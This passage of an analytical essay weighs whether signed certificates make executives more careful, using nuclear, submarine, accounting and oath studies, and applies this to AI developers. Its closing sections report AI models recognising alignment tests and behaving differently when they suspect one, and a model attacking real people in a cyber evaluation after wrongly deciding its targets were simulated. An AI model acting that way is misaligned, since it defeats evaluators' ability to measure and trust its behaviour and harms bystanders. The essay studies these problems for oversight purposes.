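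The two engineers fared badly even though they had raised concerns. In 2000 Siemaszko had written that the lid had to be free of deposits before anyone could inspect the nozzles properly, and had placed a formal hold on restarting the plant. Geisen lifted the hold, saying that staff would clean the lid first, but they never finished. By the next year Siemaszko was drafting the claim that staff had inspected nearly everything. Goyal's objections became evidence that he had known the letters were wrong when he signed. The form had no equivalent of the crossed-out sentence on NASA's 2006 certificate, so he could only agree or refuse.

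### How a British operator gets approval

British law asks for less swearing and more reviewing. Every nuclear site needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which attaches 36 standard conditions. One of them requires the company to have adequate arrangements for writing and assessing safety cases. For a change that could have serious consequences, a safety case normally passes through four groups:

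1. The company's engineers write it.
2. A separate team inside the company, which had no part in writing it, carries out an independent assessment.
3. The company's nuclear safety committee, which includes outsiders, gives its advice. If the company intends to reject any of the advice, it must tell ONR and explain why.
4. ONR's inspectors examine the parts they consider most important and decide whether to give permission.

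A reactor also needs ONR's consent to restart after each periodic shutdown. Nobody swears that the safety case is true. The company remains responsible for safety even after ONR agrees, and breaking a licence condition is a crime.

In March 2018, EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, had a problem rather like FirstEnergy's. It had shut down a reactor at Hunterston in Scotland to inspect the graphite bricks in its core, and estimated that they had about 370 cracks, more than the 350 its safety case allowed. EDF wrote a new case for operating with more cracks, and had to show that the control rods would still drop into place during a severe earthquake. ONR let the reactor restart in August 2020, but only for about six months of operation.

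FirstEnergy got its answer in three months and EDF waited more than two years, but the two cases aren't quite comparable. EDF's reactor was already shut, so the company lost money each week the argument continued, while FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor was still running and earning money. A regulator that wants good evidence from an AI developer would do better to ask for it before release than to ask the developer to justify keeping a model on sale.

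An independent assessor at Davis-Besse would probably have asked to see the 2000 tape, because the dispute was about what it showed. But the British assessors work for the company, and the Nimrod's independent adviser approved reports it hadn't read. The third group helps guard against these weaknesses. At Hallam's company, a rule that the regulator must be told about any advice she rejects would take almost no effort, and would make it much harder for an unwelcome opinion to be dropped between the engineers giving it and Hallam signing.

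### The weapons laboratories' yearly letters

Every year, the directors of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories must each put in writing their personal assessment of the weapons in their laboratory's care. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, while its weapons were ageing. President Clinton introduced the assessment in 1995, and Congress made it law in 2002. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of the weapons, and Sandia is responsible for most of the rest. Each director assesses whether the weapons are safe and reliable and will perform as designed, and must say whether any problem requires an underground test. The commander of the nuclear forces sends a separate assessment.

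Staff at the laboratories take sample weapons apart every year, test the components and compare computer simulations with data from the old explosions. They express much of the result as a ratio,

confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty.

Suppose the first stage of a bomb must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second, and simulations predict 8, give or take 2. The margin is 8 − 5 = 3, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. If ageing lowers the prediction to 7, the ratio falls to 1 and the designers have nothing in reserve. The ratio would also fall to 1 if the prediction stayed at 8 but scientists found that the uncertainty was 3. Using the ratio makes it harder for a good average result to conceal uncertainty, but somebody still has to estimate that uncertainty, and for a rare failure the estimate may be mostly judgement. AI developers would find the ratio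 even harder to calculate, because nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring how far a model is from danger.

The law requires each director to appoint a "red team" of experts to challenge the assessment, and the team's findings go into the director's report. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's weapons. They have competed for design work since the 1950s, so the reviewers understand the subject and have some motive to find a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals too, but they don't routinely give each other access to their unreleased models.

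Congress gave the directors unusual protection. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy must forward the reports to the President unchanged, though they may attach comments, and the President must send them on to Congress. Another provision forbids anyone, including the President's representatives, to punish or restrain a director for giving the President or Congress a professional view on the stockpile. Hallam lacks these protections. If she told her board that a model was too dangerous to release, the chief executive could dismiss her the same day and give the board a shorter version of her argument.

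The directors do face some pressure, because at Los Alamos and Livermore the director also heads the private company that runs the laboratory for a government fee. But a director who reports a fault in a warhead may well receive money to study it, whereas an AI executive who reports a fault in a model delays her own company's revenue. So some of the directors' candour may come from their incentives rather than from the legal protection.

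The laboratory directors have completed more than 25 of these yearly assessments without calling for a return to nuclear testing. That could mean the assessments are good, or that directors are reluctant to ask for something so politically controversial. The reports are classified, so outsiders can't compare what a director wrote one year with what the laboratory found the next.

### SUBSAFE

The US submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed in the engine room. Spraying seawater would then have disabled electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and the crew couldn't empty the ballast tanks fast enough to rise. During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers had used ultrasound to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, and about 14% of those tested were below standard.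 At that rate, about 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard, but the yard didn't test the rest before Thresher went back to sea.

The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme within two months. A SUBSAFE certificate covers only whether the hull and pipes will keep the sea out at the submarine's permitted depth and whether the crew can get back to the surface if water gets in. The reactor comes under a separate organisation, and the certificate doesn't cover weapons or most fires. In 2012 a shipyard painter started a fire aboard the submarine Miami, and the Navy scrapped the boat because repairs would have cost too much. The fire wasn't a SUBSAFE failure, because the programme wasn't designed to prevent arson.

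The narrow scope lets the Navy be strict about proof. It requires "objective quality evidence", a statement of fact about the quality of a part or piece of work, based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. For a hull weld, the evidence would include the metal's composition, the welder's qualification and the inspection results. An experienced foreman's opinion that the weld is sound doesn't count. If the records are missing, the Navy treats the weld as uncertified even if it is perfect, and the yard has to produce new evidence, redo the work or get formal permission to depart from the rule.

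Siemaszko's claim about a "majority" of nozzles would soon have failed under this standard. He would have needed a recording of each of the 69 nozzles, clear enough for somebody else to reach the same conclusion. Hallam could meet the same standard for claims such as "we ran these 40 tests on the version we are releasing, and here are the complete results", but not for "the model isn't scheming", because nobody yet knows which measurements would establish that.

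Three groups share control. The programme manager controls the budget and schedule. An independent technical authority sets the requirements, and only it can approve an exception. A safety and quality office checks that everyone has followed the requirements. The manager can choose the cheapest option the technical authority accepts, but can't add other options. At Thiokol, by contrast, Robert Lund had to act as both technical authority and manager on the same phone call.

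The Navy audits the shipyards and other organisations that do the work, and separately audits each submarine before its first sea trials or its return from a major overhaul. To keep the certificate current, maintenance staff have to repeat certain inspections on schedule. If they miss one, the Navy can restrict how deep the submarine may dive. An AI company could similarly limit a model to a smaller group of users when its tests fall out of date, which is easier to enforce than a choice between full release and withdrawal.

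Even so, the paperwork can be false. Between 1985 and 2017 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, much of it for submarine hulls. The auditors missed this, but in 2017 a colleague who was preparing to take over her job noticed altered test records. Thomas received two and a half years in prison, and the foundry paid $10.9 million. The records were in the correct form and properly signed, so the only reliable way to catch her was to test some of the steel again.

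### What the loss record can prove

The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, and it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea. Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, had no certificate because the Navy had postponed some of the necessary work.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years after Thresher, but that rate includes two world wars, when crews made dangerous voyages in hastily built boats. From the end of the Second World War to the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost three submarines in about 18 years. At that rate, it would have lost about ten in the following 63 years. It lost one, so chance probably doesn't explain the improvement.

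It is much harder to say what caused the drop in submarine losses. After Thresher, the Navy also redesigned the emergency system for emptying ballast tanks, replaced many brazed joints with welded ones and changed how it trained crews. Nuclear submarines replaced the older diesel boats, and the fleet eventually shrank. The loss of Scorpion is also weak evidence for the certificate, because experts still disagree about why it sank. If one of its own torpedoes exploded, as some think, better pipes might not have saved it. Britain's Royal Navy, which has its own safety system and a smaller fleet, hasn't lost a submarine at sea since 1951.

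The signature is the part of SUBSAFE whose effect is hardest to isolate. A SUBSAFE certificate comes with tests, records, an independent technical authority and audits, any of which could have prevented a loss without the signature. The signature may have made all of them work better, since an officer who can't sign without evidence has to make the shipyard produce it. To measure that effect, the Navy would have had to run some yards with the same tests and audits but no certificate, which it has understandably never done.

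## Whether signing changes behaviour

On 27 June 2002, the SEC ordered American executives at companies with more than $1.2 billion in yearly revenue to swear to their companies' accounts. On 29 August, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it extended certification to every listed company. For the roughly two months in between, researchers could compare companies whose executives had to certify with companies whose executives didn't, a kind of comparison the Navy never had for SUBSAFE.

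### Share prices and the 2002 oaths

Most studies of the order look at share prices. If investors suspected that many companies' accounts were false, and an oath reassured them, a company's shares should have risen when its officers signed. Researchers look for an "abnormal return", the part of a price change that the wider market doesn't explain. If a company's shares normally move in line with the market but rise 3% on a day when the market rises 2%, the abnormal return is 1%.

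In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) tested this on the 688 companies that had to file by 14 August. They found no significant abnormal return when companies certified, or when the deadline passed for those that hadn't. Haslem's explanation, reported by Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher*, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

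The refusals are a weak test, though. More than 95% of the companies certified, and the fewer than 35 that didn't were all bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble. No company that everyone trusted refused, and if one had, its shares might have moved a great deal.

Banks may be different because outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of their loans and trading positions. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) studied 40 large American banks covered by the order. On the day a bank certified, its shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

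Hirtle then split the banks by the date they certified. The first two to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%. Banks that hadn't yet certified also rose that day, perhaps because investors now expected them to sign too. Adding each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own signing day gives a total of 0.85% to 1%, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

Hirtle checked other explanations for the gain. Many of the banks filed their quarterly reports on the day they certified, but the gain was similar for the 15 that did not. The 25 next-largest banks, which the order didn't cover, had no gain on the same dates.

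Even so, the result depends heavily on one day, the day after President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act also applied to the 25 smaller banks, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But those banks had average assets of about $10 billion, compared with $85 billion for the banks under the order, so investors may have expected the Act to affect the two groups differently.

*CEOs CFOs swearing by the numbers* (2006), by Chang, Chen, Liao and Mishra, reports share-price gains for certifying companies in general. The gains were larger where an oath ought to matter most, at companies that were under investigation, booked revenue aggressively or used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the shares also narrowed, a sign that dealers were less worried about trading with someone who knew more than they did.

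Bhattacharya and his co-authors had found no effect in much the same group of companies, so the result evidently depends on how researchers calculate a normal return. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, argue that it also depends on who signs, because investors use a chief executive's background to judge how much to trust the certificate. Paul Griffin of UC Davis told the SEC that the main effect he had found was uncertainty. Share prices became more volatile around the dates when information about the certification rules came out, especially at smaller companies.

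None of these studies can show that the oath improved anyone's conduct. The officers swore to reports that included the annual accounts for 2001, which most companies had published before the SEC issued its order. They could recheck or correct those accounts, but it was too late to prepare them more carefully. At most, a higher share price shows that investors trusted the accounts more.

### Managers who changed the business instead of the accounts

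Researchers have looked for signs of manipulation before and after Sarbanes-Oxley to find out whether the accounts themselves improved. The best-known study, *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008), covers 8,157 American companies from 1987 to 2005.

A manager can report a higher profit without earning more, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Cohen and his co-authors estimated how much managers did this from the difference between profit and cash. Suppose a company reports a profit of $10 million but its operations bring in only $7 million in cash. The other $3 million consists of accruals, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. If accruals of $1 million would be normal for a company with its sales growth and property, judging by others in its industry that year, the remaining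 $2 million is "discretionary" and may reflect manipulation.

The manager can also raise profit by changing how she runs the business. She might cut research, postpone maintenance, or offer customers a discount to buy in December instead of January. This is usually legal, and an auditor can't easily object to it, but it can cost the shareholders more than an accounting adjustment would. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), 80% of managers said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. Over half said they would delay a new project, even if it sacrificed a little value.

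Cohen and colleagues found that discretionary accruals grew from 1987, peaked in the scandal years of 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. Most of the fall was in accruals that raised profit, which is consistent with executives becoming more careful about flattering accounts. But signs that managers were changing the business to raise profit increased significantly. The same shift appeared among companies that had only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts, which had the most obvious reasons to manipulate their results.

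If this is right, the Act made accounts more honest and some business decisions worse. An executive who cuts research to reach a target can truthfully certify the resulting profit. Similarly, Hallam's company could respond to a certificate about test results by reporting every result accurately but running fewer difficult tests.

Discretionary accruals are a crude measure of manipulation. When Cohen and his co-authors read the financial statements of 12 companies with very high discretionary accruals, they found that more than half had large write-offs or restructuring charges. The others had merger charges or fast growth in unpaid bills and inventory. Some of these companies may have been manipulating their profits, but a struggling company that honestly writes off a bad acquisition can look much the same.

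Later researchers haven't fully confirmed the shift either. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but replicated the study "with mixed success". The trends depended partly on the choice of sample and statistical model, and the trade-off between the two methods was weaker after the Act. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* disagrees more sharply, reporting that both kinds of manipulation fell at first, but that accrual manipulation later returned to its old level while manipulation through changes to the business stayed lower. If so, the Act reduced accrual manipulation only temporarily.

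### Everything else that happened in 2002

Even if all these studies agreed, it would be hard to attribute a change in behaviour to certification, because so much else changed around the same time. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a regulator for auditors, stopped them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, protected whistleblowers and lengthened sentences for fraud. From 2004, auditors of larger companies had to give an opinion on internal controls. Arthur Andersen's collapse gave the other large audit firms a reason to be strict, and executives had seen television footage of other executives being arrested.

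Top executives' pay was changing too, with options reaching about 45% of it in 2001. Options give a manager a strong reason to inflate the share price temporarily. Cohen and his co-authors found that the growth in equity pay accounted for the whole rise in discretionary accruals during the scandal years. They suggested that the Act's rule on returning bonuses might explain why the link between options and manipulation later weakened. They did not credit the Act alone for the fall in manipulation, and the certificate was only one part of the Act.

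Ideally, a researcher would compare companies that differed only in whether their officers had to sign. The SEC's $1.2 billion revenue threshold nearly made this possible, because companies just above and just below it were much alike. But the smaller companies' officers also had to start signing within weeks, which left almost no time for the two groups' behaviour to diverge.

Between 2004 and 2015, Australia moved from voluntary to mandatory certification of internal controls and then abolished it, and neither change came with a package as large as Sarbanes-Oxley. Garg (2018), in *The effect of internal control certification regulatory changes*, used these changes to look for the shift that Cohen and his co-authors had reported. Companies that first certified when it became mandatory in 2008 did more to raise profit by changing how they ran the business. Companies that stopped certifying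 in 2015 moved back towards using accruals.

This is the most direct evidence that certification itself changes how managers behave, because the effect partly reversed when the requirement ended. The effect is slightly surprising, since Garg found no sign that Australian regulators had ever punished anyone for a false certificate. Managers may have worried about their reputations or expected more questions from the auditors.

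The design still has weaknesses. The mandatory period began during the global financial crisis, when many companies had other reasons to cut spending. Companies that had volunteered to certify showed less manipulation of either kind, but well-run companies are probably more willing to volunteer. Only 21 of the 243 companies in the sample that certified in 2014 did so again in 2015, so most evidently didn't think the certificate was worth keeping for its own sake.

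### Auditors who sign in their own names

Audit reports in Britain and the United States used to carry only the firm's name. For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, Britain requires the partner in charge of an audit to sign in their own name as well. By law, signing exposes the partner to no extra civil liability, so any effect must come from something other than the fear of being sued.

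In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared British companies before and after the partner leading an audit had to sign the report. Discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement, fell, and fewer companies only just reached a profit target. Auditors also became more willing to qualify their reports, which means stating publicly that something in the accounts is wrong or that they couldn't check it. Audit fees rose significantly.

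The before-and-after difference may partly reflect the financial crisis, which gave auditors everywhere reason to be nervous when the rule took effect. Carcello and Li therefore also compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results still generally suggested that audits had improved in Britain. But the crisis didn't affect every country equally, and the study covers only early experience with the rule.

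*Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) uses a cleaner comparison group: companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had been signing for at least two years. The number of analysts following British companies rose relative to this group. This weakly suggests that outsiders found the accounts more useful, but the number of analysts following a company doesn't measure the quality of its audit. Blay, Notbohm, Schelleman and Valencia (2014) studied the Dutch signature rule and found little evidence that it improved audits.

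Since 2017, an American rule has required audit firms to give the responsible partner's name to their regulator on a separate document, Form AP, which the public can search. Supporters argued that partners would feel more accountable and investors could look up each partner's record, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024). Opponents replied that partners already faced strict internal controls and outside inspection.

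Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What’s in a Name?*, took advantage of the rule's starting date. Companies whose audit reports came out before 31 January 2017 escaped it that year, so they could serve as a comparison group. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as

(change at covered companies) − (change at companies not yet covered).

If 10% of covered companies had to correct their accounts before the rule and 8% did afterwards, the rule might look like a success. But if the figure also fell by two percentage points at the other companies, the estimated effect would be zero. (These percentages are invented.)

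Cunningham and her co-authors used several measures of audit quality and more than one comparison group. They found that any immediate effect on quality or fees was limited to particular measures, comparison groups or types of company. Virginia Tech's *Sarah Stein's Research Casts Doubt on Value of PCAOB Regulation* reports that co-author Stein and her colleagues were "unable to detect a significant change in audit quality" due to the rule. The main limits are that the study covered only the start of the rule and that companies reporting before the end of January tend to have different financial years from the rest.

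By contrast, *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reports that in the rule's first year audit quality and fees rose significantly and audits finished sooner. Partners could do better work in less time by adding staff, but the combination is slightly odd. The finding based on comparison groups deserves more weight, because audits could have improved in 2017 for other reasons.

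The British and American results may differ because the requirements do. A British partner signs the audit report, while an American partner's firm enters the partner's name in a database and the partner doesn't have to sign anything publicly. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* discusses this explanation and another, that lawsuits and inspections had already made American auditors about as accountable as they were likely to become. Both are plausible. If the second is right, signatures should help most where existing checks are weakest, which would be encouraging for AI.

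Another possibility is that the crisis caused most of the British effect, leaving little difference to explain. The Dutch result supports this. But Brown, Gissel and Vitalis (2018) found in an experimental market that audit quality was higher when the public knew who the auditor was, so public naming can matter, at least in a laboratory.

### The retracted experiment on signing first

For several years the most famous evidence about signatures was *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012). The paper claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in, because by the time they reach a signature at the bottom, they have already told any lies and justified them to themselves.

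The paper had three experiments, the first two in a laboratory. In the first, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and then reported their scores on a form modelled on a tax return. Among those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who didn't sign.

The third study used 13,488 policies from a car insurer. Customers had to report their mileage and had a reason to understate it, because premiums rise with mileage. Those who signed at the top of the form apparently reported driving about 10% further than those who signed at the bottom. The result appealed to governments because moving a signature line costs almost nothing, and several agencies tried it.

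In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they couldn't reproduce the effect (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*). They ran five similar experiments with 4,559 people and a close repeat of the first laboratory study with 1,235, and none of the six showed that signing first made people more honest. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had started with very different mileages, which shouldn't happen if the forms were assigned at random.

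In August 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers cluster around a typical yearly mileage, and a few drive very long distances. In these data, roughly as many cars had been driven 5,000 miles as 25,000 or 45,000, and none more than 50,000. About half of the entries were in a different font and appeared to be copies of the others with a small random number added. The journal retracted the paper the next month.

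Dan Ariely, who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating them. The insurer said in 2023 that the published data differed substantially from what it had supplied. That year Data Colada also published evidence of tampering in the first laboratory experiment. Francesca Gino, the co-author responsible for that experiment, denied wrongdoing. Harvard investigated the paper and three others and revoked her tenure in May 2025.

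The retracted paper can't be used as evidence, but its retraction doesn't show that signatures have no effect. The 2020 experiments compared signing first with signing last, whereas Hallam needs to know whether signing makes a difference compared with not signing.

A much larger field trial is also discouraging. Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues (2017), in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, tested short messages on 627,242 Guatemalan taxpayers just before they filed online. One message was an honesty declaration, and others described the penalties for lying or what taxes pay for. None changed the average amount of tax people declared. A sample this large should have revealed any worthwhile effect, although many people may have clicked through the message without reading it.

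### Oaths that reduced cheating

People seem to take an oath more seriously when it is made with some ceremony. In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) asked people to sign a solemn oath to tell the truth before a game in which lying paid. The oath halved the number of lies when the instructions explicitly described false statements as lies, but had a weaker effect when the wording was neutral. People under oath also took longer to decide whether to lie.

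*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, with 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States. They played an online game in which they earned money, declared their income and paid tax on it. Under-declaring left them with more real money. Each participant saw one of 21 oaths or none, with an average of nearly a thousand people for each version. Forty-four expert researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected the oaths.

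Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most successful nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no reliable effect, though experts had thought them promising too. The true effect of the best oath is probably a little smaller than 8.5 points, because the best result among 21 is likely to reflect some luck as well as better wording.

Zickfeld and colleagues also asked experts and ordinary people to predict which oaths would work best. Neither group could identify the best ones, though the experts' predictions were more accurate overall. A committee drafting a certificate for AI executives would probably do no better by picking the most solemn-sounding version. It could cheaply test several versions before putting one into law. The American certificate for company accounts, whose wording nobody may change, would have been a good candidate.

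In a passage quoted by BPS Research Digest, the researchers recommend oaths as "low-key, cost-effective interventions". *Management summary Research Study "Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths"*, from Prague University of Economics and Business, suggests that managers use them inside their organisations. This seems reasonable to try, since an oath costs little, but the game differs greatly from an executive's decision. Players knew their own income exactly, had only small sums at stake, and acted alone within minutes of taking the oath. Hallam would be signing for other people's work, under pressure from colleagues, on a question whose answer she might not know.

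The players also promised to be honest before they acted, whereas a certificate normally comes after the work is finished. A company could follow the experiment's design more closely by having its head of testing promise, before testing begins, to report every result, including those from tests the company later drops. He would then be promising something specific that he could still do. Hallam would still need a certificate at the end so that its board knows what the tests found.

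### When accountability improves judgement

An honest officer can still judge the evidence badly. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed decades of psychological research on whether people think better when they expect to justify themselves. They concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most likely to weigh the evidence critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision, and hasn't revealed a view.

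The effect of having to justify a decision depends greatly on when people are told they must. Tetlock (1983) gave people evidence about a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. People who knew in advance that they would have to justify it largely avoided this mistake. Telling people only after they had read the evidence didn't help, presumably because they had already interpreted it.

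Accountability can make people defensive once they have committed themselves to a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked people for their opinions on political questions. Those who had to justify their opinions to someone whose views they didn't know thought in a more balanced way. Those who knew the other person's views tended to move towards those views, and those who had already stated a position mostly looked for more reasons to support it.

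For Hallam, this means that launch day would be the worst time to demand a signature, because she would already have told the board that the model was on schedule and would know that the chief executive wanted to release it. It would be better to name her as signatory before testing starts and have her explain her reasoning to an outside reviewer who hasn't taken a side. The Thiokol managers who reversed their recommendation on Challenger had an informed audience, but they knew which answer it wanted.

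Accountability can also encourage unhelpful caution. Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to judge a drug that would help many patients but harm some. People were more willing to tolerate the danger if the drug was already on the market, and having to justify the decision widened this gap. People who had to justify the decision were also more inclined to postpone it or pass it to someone else. An accountable officer might therefore be slow to approve a new model, which could be what the public wants, but also slow to withdraw one that people are already using.

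Psychologists long thought it better to hold people responsible for how they decided than for how things turned out. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people who had to explain how they decided made better-calibrated judgements, while holding people responsible only for results didn't improve their judgement and sometimes made it worse. This supports a certificate about what Hallam checked, rather than one that makes her liable for any accident.

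In a later experiment, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge. Forecasters who answered for both did fairly well at forecasting and at sharing knowledge.

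Unlike Hallam, the forecasters regularly found out whether they had been right. Responsibility for results can teach people something if the results arrive every few weeks. A safety officer who signs for a one in ten million risk of catastrophe will almost certainly see nothing happen, whether or not her estimate was sound. But she could answer for predictions that can soon be checked, such as how often users will get past the model's safeguards in its first month.

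### Lying, checking and actual safety

Researchers can measure lying fairly directly in experiments, because they know both what a player earned and what she declared. With executives, they have to infer manipulation from accruals or from profits that land suspiciously close to a target, and these also reflect ordinary bad luck and good management. The experiments show that some oaths reduce small lies by a useful amount, but it is still uncertain whether a certificate reduces large lies by executives. The answer may partly depend on how easily executives can reach the same goal by honest but wasteful means.

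There is much less evidence on whether signing makes people check what they sign, although that may be its main benefit. Higher British audit fees could mean that partners did more work before signing, or that they charged more for the risk to their reputations. A study that counted audit hours could distinguish between these explanations. For executives, a researcher would want to count the questions the signatory asked, the drafts she sent back, and the errors she found. Large companies have records of much of this but rarely publish them.

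A signature can also make other people check less. An employee who knows that his manager has signed a statement that there is no fraud may feel that reporting fraud is now the manager's responsibility, or he may be afraid to accuse the manager of a second lie. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore suggest a related effect at the level of the company, where being subject to the strict standards of Sarbanes-Oxley gave companies a kind of legitimacy that could partly shield them from the consequences of breaking the rules.

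None of these studies measured safety. Accuracy is the whole aim of accounts and tax returns, but not of a safety report. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would have to compare the number of accidents with and without a signature, which is hard because serious accidents are rare.

Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to look for an effect of certification. Since January 2002, American safety rules have required a company executive to certify the yearly summary of injuries at each workplace. The revision that introduced this requirement also changed which injuries employers had to record, so a simple comparison with 2001 would be misleading. An executive who takes the certificate seriously may also make staff record injuries they used to ignore, so the recorded number could rise while the workplace became safer. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting hospital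 admissions or compensation claims, which don't depend on the certified summary.

A regulator could test whether signing changes behaviour by introducing a signature requirement at some workplaces before others, in random order. This wouldn't work for frontier AI, because there are only about a dozen developers and the comparison would require waiting for enough catastrophes to occur. But each developer runs many safety tests and could require a signed statement for a random half of them. An outside reviewer who didn't know which tests had signed statements could then look for missing results, errors and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The experiment would take a few months and would measure how carefully the tests were checked, rather than how safe the systems were.

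## The argument for certification by AI executives, premise by premise

Even if an experiment found that signed statements led to better-checked tests, that would establish only part of the case for making an AI executive certify safety. The full argument needs six premises:

1. An executive takes more care when a false statement would cost her personally.
2. She can obtain the relevant facts.
3. Someone can judge whether the sentence she signs is true or false.
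4. She can refuse to sign, and her refusal stops the decision.
5. If she signs falsely, someone will probably find out and punish her.
6. The gains exceed the harms.

A certificate can still do some good if one of these premises is false. If Hallam reads the safety case properly because she has to sign for it, that helps even if nobody would have caught her lying. But relying on prison sentences requires nearly all of the premises to be true.

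### Taking more care

A busy executive won't closely read all the safety paperwork her AI company produces unless she has a reason to. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Having to sign such a report gives her a reason to spend two days on it, and she might find a mistake. When METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February report, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". An executive with no technical training could catch that by asking to see the answers.

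Personal penalties may do little to change these executives' behavior, because they already have a great deal to lose. Much of their wealth is usually in the company's shares, and a disaster caused by their model would probably end their careers. A $1 million fine would matter little to someone worth a billion dollars. The most dangerous executive may also sincerely believe that the release is worth the risk, and would say so to a judge.

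But liability for a particular sentence gives Hallam a reason to check it, whereas fear of a disaster mostly makes her hope that none happens. The experiments on oaths and the studies of company accounts support a modest version of this. It is plausible that a certificate would make her ask more questions, but much less plausible that it would make her better at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

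### Getting the facts

Hallam can order anyone on her staff to answer a question, and she can see results for models that outsiders don't know exist. No regulator can get this information as quickly. But there are some relevant facts that nobody at the company knows.

For 11 months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for its contractors' conversations with its models, a total of 133 million exchanges (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*). The company disclosed the gap in August and downgraded its February verdict. It hadn't noticed the gap earlier, as ai.rud.is points out, so an officer could have certified the February report in good faith. She could also have found the gap by asking for a list of all the traffic that bypassed the filters, which an engineer could probably have compiled within days.

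Facts about how a model will behave are harder to get. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That matters if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times. It suspects a test in 960 runs and behaves well in all of them. In the other 40 runs it misbehaves four times. The testers report a failure rate of 4 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4%. But if customers' ordinary work never looks like a test to the model, the better estimate is 4 ÷ 40 = 10%, which is 25 times higher and rests on only 40 runs. (These numbers are invented.)

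A model can also behave worse in a test than it would in real use. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's own cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So a developer can't assume that a model behaves at its best in a test, or dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought nobody real was involved.

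Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts in one automated audit had evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company says little about how, or how much, this changed the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

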